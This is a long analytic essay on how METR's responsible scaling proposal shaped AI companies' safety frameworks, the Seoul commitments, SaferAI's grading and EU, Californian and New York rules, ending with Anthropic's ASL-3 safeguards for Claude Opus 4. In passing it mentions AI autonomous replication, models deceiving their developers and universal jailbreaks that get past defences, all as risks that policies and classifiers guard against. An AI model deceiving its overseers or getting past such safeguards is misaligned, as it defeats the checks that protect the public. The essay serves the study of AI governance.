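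Anthropic also addressed the problem METR had faced when testing GPT-4 without being able to fine-tune it. A model counted as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous capability or if someone could bring it out with further work for less than 1% of the original training cost, so refusals did not lower a model's level.

**Response.** Anthropic committed to pause scaling, delay deployment or both whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the level it was reaching. If a test gave a positive result and the containment measures were not ready, it would stop training and investigate. What followed depended on the findings:

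- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one, update the policy and continue.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The obvious weakness is that Anthropic itself would decide whether a warning was false.

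Anthropic's policy had a narrower escape clause than the one METR proposed a week later. Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help defend against it. It would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible. When judging how much risk a model added, Anthropic would also not count other companies' language models as part of the existing risk, since otherwise each company could justify a dangerous release by pointing to the previous one.

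Anthropic's board had to approve any changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report to both every quarter on how well the company was keeping its commitments. Anthropic would announce changes before they took effect and publish test results where possible.

These measures all consist of internal oversight and disclosure, whereas METR wanted outsiders to be able to verify compliance. External audits appear only in Anthropic's early guesses about ASL-4. IAPS criticized this in March 2024 and recommended outside scrutiny of individual test results at ASL-3 or sooner. It also noted that Anthropic had not committed to alerting governments to dangerous findings, apart from the consultation in an extreme emergency. But it praised the pause commitment and wanted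 other companies to copy it.

### What Anthropic acknowledged

On the first page of the policy, Anthropic described its commitments as "designed in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals (later renamed METR) were developing. It also thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In the announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired its approach, and called the group's expertise "instrumental" in designing Anthropic's evaluation procedures.

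These statements also largely explain the odd order of publication. Anthropic referred to a framework still "being developed", so it had evidently seen METR's ideas before the public did. METR cited Anthropic's announcement on its own page. Neither organization explained the week's gap, but most likely they were writing in parallel and Anthropic finished first.

This acknowledgement is unusually specific, and the autonomy tests support it, even though credit is easy to give and Anthropic had a reason to be generous with it. Anthropic hoped other developers would adopt similar policies, which is easier if the idea comes from an independent nonprofit rather than a competitor.

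It is harder to say what Anthropic would have done without METR. The comparison with biosafety levels does not appear on METR's page, and Anthropic had already run its own tests for biological risks. Anthropic would quite possibly have published some kind of safety policy in 2023 anyway. It is much less certain that the policy would have tied a promise to pause to the results of particular tests, and METR's contribution seems most likely to have mattered there.

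### The British government asks for policies

Britain was due to host an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park at the start of November. In September, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan had asked leading companies to set out their safety policies, according to the UK Government's October 27 press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The companies' replies came out the same day as the press release, along with the government's own paper on good practice.

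The request to the seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) covered nine areas. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed responsible capability scaling first, ahead of model evaluations, security for model weights and labels for AI-generated material.

The UK Government said that a company practising responsible capability scaling would decide in advance which risks to monitor and whom to notify if it found them. It would also state the level of dangerous capability at which it would slow or pause its work until it had better safety mechanisms. Apart from the duty to notify, this is very close to METR's limits and response. The government added that none of this was mandatory.

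The government did not credit METR in either the request or the press release, so the link is an inference. METR had opportunities to influence officials, since Christiano sat on the expert panel that commented on the UK Government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the same summit. But Donelan had spoken of responsible scaling before METR published its page, and Anthropic could equally have passed the idea on. Anthropic also listed British proposals among the inspirations for its own policy, so ideas may have travelled in both directions.

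Anthropic had the easiest reply to write because it could describe the policy it already had. It answered the government by letter on October 5, according to *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the part of the reply about such policies, Anthropic said it would like all frontier developers to adopt them.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* graded the replies against the government's list of practices, giving Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. Anthropic did particularly well on capability scaling because it was the only company that had published a policy by then. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares found most of the government's requests fine but had reservations about the exercise as a whole, noting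 that some key priorities were not matters for company policy.

Microsoft (2023) described an older arrangement, a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI whose processes dated from 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release, and the board had already reviewed GPT-4. Microsoft stressed that it had set this up well before any regulation or outside commitment required it.

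### OpenAI's plans in October

OpenAI did not yet have a policy to show the government. Its *Frontier risk and preparedness*, published in October, announced a new Preparedness team under Aleksander Mądry. The team would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" covering tests for dangerous capabilities, protective actions and a structure for oversight.

One of the four risks the team would track was "autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA)". Both the term and its abbreviation are METR's; the White House commitments used "self-replication". This is good evidence that METR influenced how OpenAI thought about the risk, but weaker evidence that it influenced the policy, because OpenAI could have picked up the term when METR tested GPT-4 for this ability before its release.

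In its reply to the British government, OpenAI (2023) wrote that the Deployment Safety Board had some of the features people often discussed in connection with responsible scaling policies, such as a focus on the most capable systems and an emphasis on adversarial testing. But the board made decisions only about deployment, not about whether to train a model.

OpenAI also said it had chosen a different name because capabilities can increase dramatically without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms, and it wanted its policy to cover those gains too. This is a strange reason, since METR and Anthropic had both defined "scaling" broadly enough to include such gains. Whatever the real reason, OpenAI knew of responsible scaling policies and regarded its own document as a counterpart to them.

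The date of this explanation is uncertain. An archived copy of the reply already uses the name Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI used the earlier name in its announcement, and Microsoft referred in its own reply to an "in-progress Responsible Development Policy". OpenAI probably edited the text later and may have added the explanation then. Either way, OpenAI does not say in the reply that it took its approach from METR.

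### The Preparedness Framework

On December 18, 2023, OpenAI released its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which tracks four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. Persuasion has no counterpart in Anthropic's policy or in METR's examples. OpenAI also committed to keep looking for dangers it had not thought of, which partly addresses Campos's earlier complaint about lists of named capabilities.

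OpenAI would score a model as low, medium, high or critical in each category. It would do this twice, first without safeguards and in versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, then with safeguards in place. The second score would determine whether OpenAI could release the model or develop it further.

| Level | What the model can do, in the weapons category | If the risk stays at this level with safeguards |
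|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives help comparable to textbooks and search engines | OpenAI may deploy |
| Medium | Helps existing experts to create a known threat | OpenAI may deploy |
| High | Helps anyone with basic training to create a known threat, or lets an expert develop a new one | No deployment, but development may continue |
| Critical | Helps anyone at all to create a known threat, lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process without human intervention | No further development, except to improve safety |

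If a model was rated "high" without safeguards, or OpenAI forecast that it would be, the company had to harden its defences against theft. If the rating was "critical", OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that the model would not begin critically dangerous tasks without explicit instructions.

Under these rules, OpenAI's Preparedness team ran the tests and reported monthly. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appointed, assessed the evidence and made recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designated, made the decisions and could do so without the advisory group. The board could reverse these decisions. Mowshowitz had wanted outside oversight before a company weakened a commitment, but OpenAI's leadership could change the framework through this same process.

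On METR's components, OpenAI's limits covered more dangers than Anthropic's, and OpenAI planned to test more often, at every doubling of effective compute instead of every quadrupling. But OpenAI called its own thresholds speculative, and its sample scorecard had the letter X in place of results and pass marks. "We really need to have science," Mądry said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), and the framework was partly a plan to develop that science.

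OpenAI was also more reluctant about stopping. It described pausing as a last resort, though potentially a necessary one, and unlike Anthropic, it did not promise to arrange its finances for a pause. But its policy had nothing like METR's escape clause. It promised that independent third parties would audit its test results, which was more than Anthropic had offered at ASL-3. In OpenAI's worked examples, though, the audits depended on finding "qualified and effective auditors".

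In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI policy researcher, described the document as a responsible scaling policy under another name. A day later he added that he liked the structure but feared that the "high" and "critical" thresholds were far too high. He thought a system might plausibly kill everyone without reaching "critical" in any category, which would be a fatal flaw. A policy can have all of METR's components and still set its thresholds too high.

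### Grading the evidence

In the framework, OpenAI recognized other organizations for "contributing to action in this space too", and gave as its example the publication of responsible scaling policies, METR's idea, with a link to METR's page. This is a courtesy to people doing similar work, and OpenAI did not say that it had learned anything from them. Twelve days earlier, Mądry (2023) had described the coming framework to a Senate forum in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, without mentioning METR. He presented it as the product of OpenAI's experience releasing successively stronger models, and as one way of meeting the White House commitments.

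OpenAI explicitly credited METR on May 28, 2026, when it released its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complied with new laws in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). The company wrote that its approach "draws on the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies first introduced by METR". METR's proposal had become a standard reference by then, so this is weaker evidence than an acknowledgement from 2023 would have been. It is still OpenAI's own account of where its approach came from, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to credit METR falsely.

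| Document | Acknowledgement | Shared wording | Shared structure | Timing | Link to METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Explicit and specific | Strong, including the name | Strong, weakest on accountability | Written while METR was developing its framework | Acknowledged |
| UK Government request, autumn 2023 | None | Strong | Strong on limits and response | Donelan used the language before METR's page appeared | Inferred, by an unknown route |
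| OpenAI summit reply and October plans | Mentions such policies, no credit | Strong on one risk, ARA | Moderate, as only an outline existed | A month after METR's page | Inferred |
| OpenAI framework, December 2023 | Courtesy in 2023, explicit in 2026 | Moderate, mostly closer to Anthropic | Strong | Twelve weeks after METR's page | Inferred in 2023, acknowledged in 2026 |

The summit is a rival explanation for these policies, since companies that expect a government to publish their answers have a reason to produce something. Anthropic published its policy in the same month as the request and must have begun work on it earlier, so the summit cannot explain much about that policy. It probably helps explain why OpenAI made its announcement in October. But all seven companies received the request, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had a detailed policy of this kind by the end of the year. Part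 of the pressure was to adopt responsible scaling, so if METR had influenced the British officials, some of the summit's effect would be due to METR.

Work the companies were already doing explains their policies more than METR's influence does. Anthropic already followed most of its ASL-2 measures. OpenAI and Microsoft had been using capability thresholds since 2021, before METR existed, so OpenAI did not learn from METR to review dangerous models before release.

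There is also good evidence that OpenAI borrowed from Anthropic. Anthropic had separated the risks of "merely possessing" a model from those of its "active use", and called the corresponding safeguards containment and deployment measures. OpenAI made the same division, using the words "containment", "possession" and "active use". It also measured progress in effective compute, as Anthropic did. The terms "active use" and "effective compute" do not appear on METR's page. The borrowing continued in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which notes that two of the company's new internal reports parallel Anthropic's.

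If OpenAI imitated Anthropic, METR may still have influenced it, mostly through Anthropic's example, because Anthropic had credited METR with the underlying framework. If METR changed anything at OpenAI, it was most likely by prompting the rule against developing a critical model any further. The older safety board had dealt only with releases, while METR had asked companies to also say when they would stop scaling. But Anthropic had published such a rule three months before OpenAI did, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows which of the two it was following.

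## How the policies spread to other developers and into law, 2024 to 2026

At the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only developers with detailed frontier safety frameworks. By March 2025 twelve companies had published one, and by the end of that year European and American rules required such documents. Governments seem to have done more than METR to cause this, although they asked for much the same kind of document METR had proposed. The company METR most clearly helped with its framework is G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that is not among the leading developers.

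### Google DeepMind and the Seoul pledge

Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. The framework sets capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose heightened risk unless the company adds safeguards. According to the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the company's researchers identify the main ways a model could cause harm in a given field, then set the level at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. In biosecurity, a model reaches one level if it can significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and another if it can significantly help someone with a PhD develop a new one.

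Google DeepMind's framework resembles Anthropic's and OpenAI's in structure, but its promises are softer. Stein-Perlman, who had feared that OpenAI's thresholds were too high, called the framework "weak and unambitious" in the title of a post the day after its release. He liked the revised version's new attention to models that might deceive their developers, but thought its recommended security levels were low. He also found the text "not very commitment-y" because the company wrote only that it intended to evaluate its most powerful models regularly.

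METR's influence on this document is hard to judge. METR had worked with Google DeepMind on pilot evaluations, and in 2023 Christiano had co-written a paper on dangerous-capability evaluations with Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and others. Some Google DeepMind staff had therefore helped develop the underlying ideas before METR published its proposal.

Four days after Google DeepMind's release, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, the successor to the British one. Each company promised to publish a framework setting thresholds for intolerable risk, explaining how it would keep risks below them, and describing what it would do if it could not. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model at all. All 16 companies had now made a pause commitment, the central part of METR's proposal. However, each company would choose its own thresholds,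 and nobody could enforce the promise.

The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In November 2024, METR still counted three detailed policies, and mentioned a fourth from Magic, a small developer of coding models, in a footnote. By March 2025 it counted twelve, having added Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Most of these appeared around the deadline. G42 published its policy in early February, as Cabral (2025) reported in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*.

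METR's proposal had been public since September 2023, but few of these companies had acted on it before they promised governments that they would write a framework. The Seoul pledge is enough to explain why Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others wrote one, whether or not their staff had read METR's proposal. METR may still have influenced them through the pledge, which commits companies to set thresholds and plan responses, much as METR had proposed. As with the earlier British request, this is an inference from similar wording.

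METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, showed in December 2025 that six signatories of the pledge had still published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

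### METR's advice to G42

G42 says it built its framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". In its press release, it credits the two groups' insights with helping to shape its governance and its strategies for reducing risk. SaferAI is a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management. Siméon Campos, who attacked METR's proposal in 2023 as risk management done wrong, works there.

One of G42's rules closely follows METR's original bioweapons example. G42 sets four levels of protection against misuse and four levels of security. It must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of protection, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. METR's advice is a likely source of this rule because G42 acknowledges METR's help, though the resemblance alone would be weak evidence.

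It's less clear that this changed what G42 did. The framework's initial thresholds cover biological threats and cyberattacks, and autonomous operation is only a possible later addition. G42 also presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model does worse on relevant public benchmarks than another organization's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold. This is a sensible way for a company behind the frontier to save effort, but it means G42 may go a long time without having to run a demanding test, let alone pause.

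Magic was in a similar position when it wrote its AGI Readiness Policy in 2024. The policy is mostly a promise to write a fuller one later. Once its models exceeded 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Magic promised to add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards before developing the models substantially further or releasing them. Magic's board could raise the threshold after hearing from outside advisers on security and AI safety, if public evidence emerged that more capable models were safe to spread freely.

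METR later published an example framework for companies not yet at the frontier, and Magic's policy is the sort of document such a company might write. This doesn't show whether METR advised Magic, which could have found the idea of a capability trigger in Anthropic's policy, in OpenAI's or on METR's page.

### METR's comparisons and templates

In 2023 METR described what a good policy should contain, and from August 2024 it also described what companies had actually written, in successive editions of *Common Elements*. The November 2024 edition sorts excerpts from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies under eight headings. The March 2025 edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers twelve policies and credits METR with introducing the concept. In December 2025 METR updated the comparison again, adding the relevant passages of European and Californian rules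 under each heading, beside the companies' commitments.

METR calls the comparison descriptive, not a set of recommendations, and says that including a policy in its index does not endorse the policy's substance. It hopes that easy access will lead to more "dialogue, comparison, and critique". The index is probably most useful for tracking revisions. By November 2026, METR listed nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, which lets outsiders check what each revision removed.

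METR also offers to talk with developers considering a policy, and it has written drafts for them to adapt. One is the framework for companies not yet at the frontier. Another, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is written from the perspective of a hypothetical frontier developer, with sample wording and gaps to fill in. METR calls both drafts illustrative and says the second does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

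METR placed the second draft in the public domain, so any company may copy it without acknowledgement. This makes the wording easier to adopt, but METR is less likely to get credit for it. If companies use the draft, METR may have more influence than their citations suggest, but establishing that would require better evidence.

### Nine headings, different promises

The December 2025 comparison has nine headings because METR split the earlier one on halting into two:

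- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- full elicitation, meaning that testers try to bring out everything a model can do
- timing and frequency of evaluations
- accountability
- updates to the policy over time

These correspond closely to METR's five components of 2023. Thresholds are the limits, security and deployment safeguards are the protections, elicitation and timing belong to evaluation, the two halting conditions are the response, and updates were originally part of accountability. The match shows that the policies fit METR's scheme, but it is much weaker evidence that the twelve companies adopted METR's design, because METR drew up both lists and would naturally sort other people's documents by the questions it already considered important.

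The headings also say little about the strength of a promise. G42 and Naver, a South Korean internet company, both have entries under the following four:

| Heading | G42 | Naver |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | Four levels, the highest strong enough to resist concerted attempts at misuse with state support | "Appropriate guardrails" that have proven effective, then continuous monitoring |
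| Halting deployment | Must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level | Says that "in theory" there may be cases where it should not deploy a system |
| Accountability | A governance board of four senior officers, with annual outside audits | A centre for discussion, a working group and the company's board, which decides |
| Updates | Annual outside review, and a more advanced threshold once a model reaches the current one | Continuous updates as circumstances change |

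An outsider with access to G42's test results could tell if G42 broke its deployment rule, but it is hard to imagine what would count as Naver breaking its own. Naver does better in one respect, because its board of directors or the board's risk committee makes the final decisions, whereas G42's governance board consists of company managers.

The leading developers differ in the same way. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Under the heading on halting deployment, METR quotes OpenAI's rule that the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". This rule specifies who decides but sets no condition for stopping. Google DeepMind may judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks, so its standard could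 fall if its competitors' standards did.

METR concludes that if safeguards cannot meet predefined standards, "the frameworks commit to halting development and/or deployment of the model". This describes G42's and Microsoft's frameworks fairly, but it credits Naver's with a stronger commitment than these excerpts show.

### Grading the frameworks

SaferAI has made the most detailed attempt to measure such differences. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve companies against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Campos is a co-author, and the criteria include much of what he had found missing from METR's proposal.

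The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. Risk identification covers how a company finds and models dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Risk analysis covers how much risk the company accepts and which measurements show it is within that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

For each criterion, a researcher gave the framework between 0% (no mention) and 100% (the highest possible standard), and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. A framework that mentions a practice with few details gets 25%, and one with a structured approach but important gaps gets 50%. Firm promises score higher than statements that a company "may consider" something. In simplified form, if criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ* and company *j* scores *sᵢⱼ* on it, then

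company's score = Σᵢ *wᵢ* *sᵢⱼ*

peer ceiling = Σᵢ *wᵢ* maxⱼ *sᵢⱼ*

The peer ceiling is what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
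| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
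| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard that other industries took decades to reach, so the low totals by themselves are less informative than the gap between the median and the ceiling. A typical company could triple its score by adopting provisions that its peers had already published. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy the risk officers, board committees and internal audits used in banking or aviation. In risk analysis even the ceiling is low, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

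The results show two problems that Campos had complained about earlier. No company scored above 10% on having a process to discover unforeseen kinds of risk, although OpenAI had promised in 2023 to keep looking for them. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. METR's proposal had asked for neither in any detail, so companies may have copied its omissions along with its structure. They may also have avoided both tasks because they were difficult and unwelcome.

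Most companies described pausing with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and left unclear who had the final say. Outside checks were rare or narrow. G42 scored 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75% for promising a roughly annual outside review, which it limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could show that Anthropic had written the required reports, but not that the safeguards described in them worked. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit.

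Sixteen of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The frontier companies might learn from these provisions. But Stelling and colleagues also suggest that other companies find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. This seems a serious possibility for G42, and it makes METR's success there weaker evidence of its leverage over frontier companies.

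The study has a disclosed conflict of interest because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The reasoning for each of the 780 scores is public, so readers can check G42's. The larger limitation is that the scores measure only the text of the frameworks. A company gets credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to matter, and for promising an audit even if it hires a poor auditor. Stelling and colleagues say they cannot detect such failings.

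Companies may also ignore their own policies. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, which normally reports a model's test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 had also contained specific capability thresholds and a commitment to outside testing of safeguards. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. xAI removed the thresholds and the commitment to outside testing from the final version, published in August. Stelling and colleagues caution that revisions can reflect learning, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its commitments unless it explains the change.

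Other ratings give different results because they measure different things. SaferAI based its first ratings, in 2024, on all of a company's public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models. AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% for their broader safety practices, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead for its framework. Meta's framework described concrete scenarios in which a model could lead to catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's wording left more to the company's discretion.

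*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it often remains unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and proposes that outsiders check. It names Anthropic and G42 as the companies that had already promised to commission such reviews.

### What European and American rules require

A law can require a company to have a framework without requiring the framework to be strict. It might require the company to publish a framework, to follow it, or to include particular thresholds and a duty to stop. Europe, California and New York have all imposed some of these requirements, but none has set a common capability threshold at which every developer must pause.

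The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers can show that they meet these obligations by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, or comply in other ways. The overview lists August 2, 2026 as the start date for the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models.

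Signatories must write a framework, keep it at least "state-of-the-art" and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. At least every 12 months, they must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. If they change it, they must record how and why. The public may see less than the regulator, because signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

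The Code goes further than the American laws on halting. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, including measurable tiers of risk, and may develop, sell or use a model only if its risks meet those criteria. This is close to METR's if-then commitment, though the company still sets the condition that triggers it. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. A company that breaks its own framework does not automatically commit an offence, but it undermines its evidence that it complies with the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

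California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Developers must describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they apply safeguards, and how they use third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards. When they release a new model, they must summarize their risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

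The law doesn't set the thresholds or impose a general duty to pause. In an analysis of an earlier version, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The law's provisions on evaluators require a developer to report its use of them, but don't seem to oblige it to hire METR or anyone else.

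Unlike voluntary policies, California's law requires developers to "comply with" their own frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, although Stelling and colleagues say that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Suppose one company has promised to stop training if its security is inadequate, and another has said that it may consider stopping. If both continue training with inadequate security, only the first has clearly broken its framework, so the law gives companies a reason to prefer noncommittal wording. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but they regard this as the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

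A company can also change its commitments, but if it materially modifies its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement is closer to the openness METR originally asked for than to the outside oversight Mowshowitz wanted, but it is more than xAI gave outsiders in 2025.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The agreed version drops the prohibition and largely follows California's law. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York lets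 the companies set the thresholds and does not require a pause.

### Evaluators' part in the laws

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter, according to their statement on a Future of Life Institute website. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a survey, provider workshops and working group meetings through which other organizations could comment on drafts. An evaluator that commented in these ways would have some influence on the Code but would not be its author.

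Under its contract with the European AI Office, METR supports the office's methods for assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. METR does not claim on its main page to have drafted the Code. Wording passed from the Code to METR in the example framework of August 2025, which METR based mainly on the Code and secondarily on its own comparison of company policies.

In California, the advocacy group Encode (2025) published a coalition letter describing SB 53 as based on the recommendations of Newsom's Joint California Policy Working Group. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, described the group as academics and industry experts. In a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media credited both the working group and Wiener, the bill's author. Evaluators may still have advised on the bill, but these supporters' statements give no basis for calling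 METR an author of the law.

METR's better claim is that it started a practice lawmakers later found ready to use. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on frontier AI regulation, suggests that governments might require developers to have a responsible capability scaling policy, and credits METR, "especially Paul Christiano", with first developing such policies. By the time California legislated, several companies the law would cover had already published one. This is roughly the testbed that Karnofsky later described, except that California made the document compulsory and left most of the precautions to the companies.

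The outcome also bears on the 2023 dispute over whether voluntary policies would lead to regulation or displace something stronger. The laws require frameworks, as Hubinger had hoped, but as Wasil can point out, they largely let companies set their own limits. Anthropic praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Existing company frameworks probably made a disclosure law easier to write and support. But SB 1047 had already failed, so it is far from clear that California would have passed anything stricter without the frameworks.

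## What the policies changed as models neared their thresholds, 2024 and 2025

The first policies required few changes from the companies while every model stayed well below the thresholds. Before May 2025, Anthropic kept all its models at ASL-2, and it already had most of the safeguards that level required. In April 2025 OpenAI still judged, in its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), that even its best models were not capable enough to pose severe risks. By July each company had released a model that it could not confidently place below a threshold for biological weapons, and both had added safeguards. They had also been rewriting their rules, mostly to make them more flexible, which makes it harder to tell what the original commitments achieved.

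### Why Anthropic acted without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined the relevant threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic would compare what such people could achieve with the model to what they could have achieved with the online resources available in 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year.

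Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 crossed this line. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some substitute tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. These results are grounds for concern, but they can't establish that a novice would succeed in building a weapon. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomized trial.

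Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, a model moved up a level when it passed the specified tests. From October 2024, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as though it had crossed. This was stricter because evaluators can seldom prove that a model is harmless.

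Anthropic describes the decision in two slightly different ways. In its announcement, *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic calls the decision proactive and notes that the policy lets it apply a higher standard than it is sure it needs. In the longer report, Anthropic says it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, which made the safeguards compulsory under the policy. Both descriptions may be right, but at different times. After testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic saw that its next model might be near the threshold. It decided to prepare the safeguards whether or not that model would need them, so that they would be ready in time and staff could start improving them. Once it had the results for Claude Opus 4, it probably could not have released the model under ASL-2 without breaking its policy. It reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model did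 not need them.

### The safeguards

Biosecurity experts had told Anthropic that making such weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill and often goes wrong. An attacker would therefore need a model's help repeatedly, and a single leaked fact would matter little. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its defences across many questions. It did not try to block every harmful fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

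The main defence was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that check users' messages and the main model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. To train them, Anthropic divided uses of its models into prohibited, sensitive but possibly acceptable, and clearly acceptable, generated artificial examples of each, and fine-tuned the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also concerns chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

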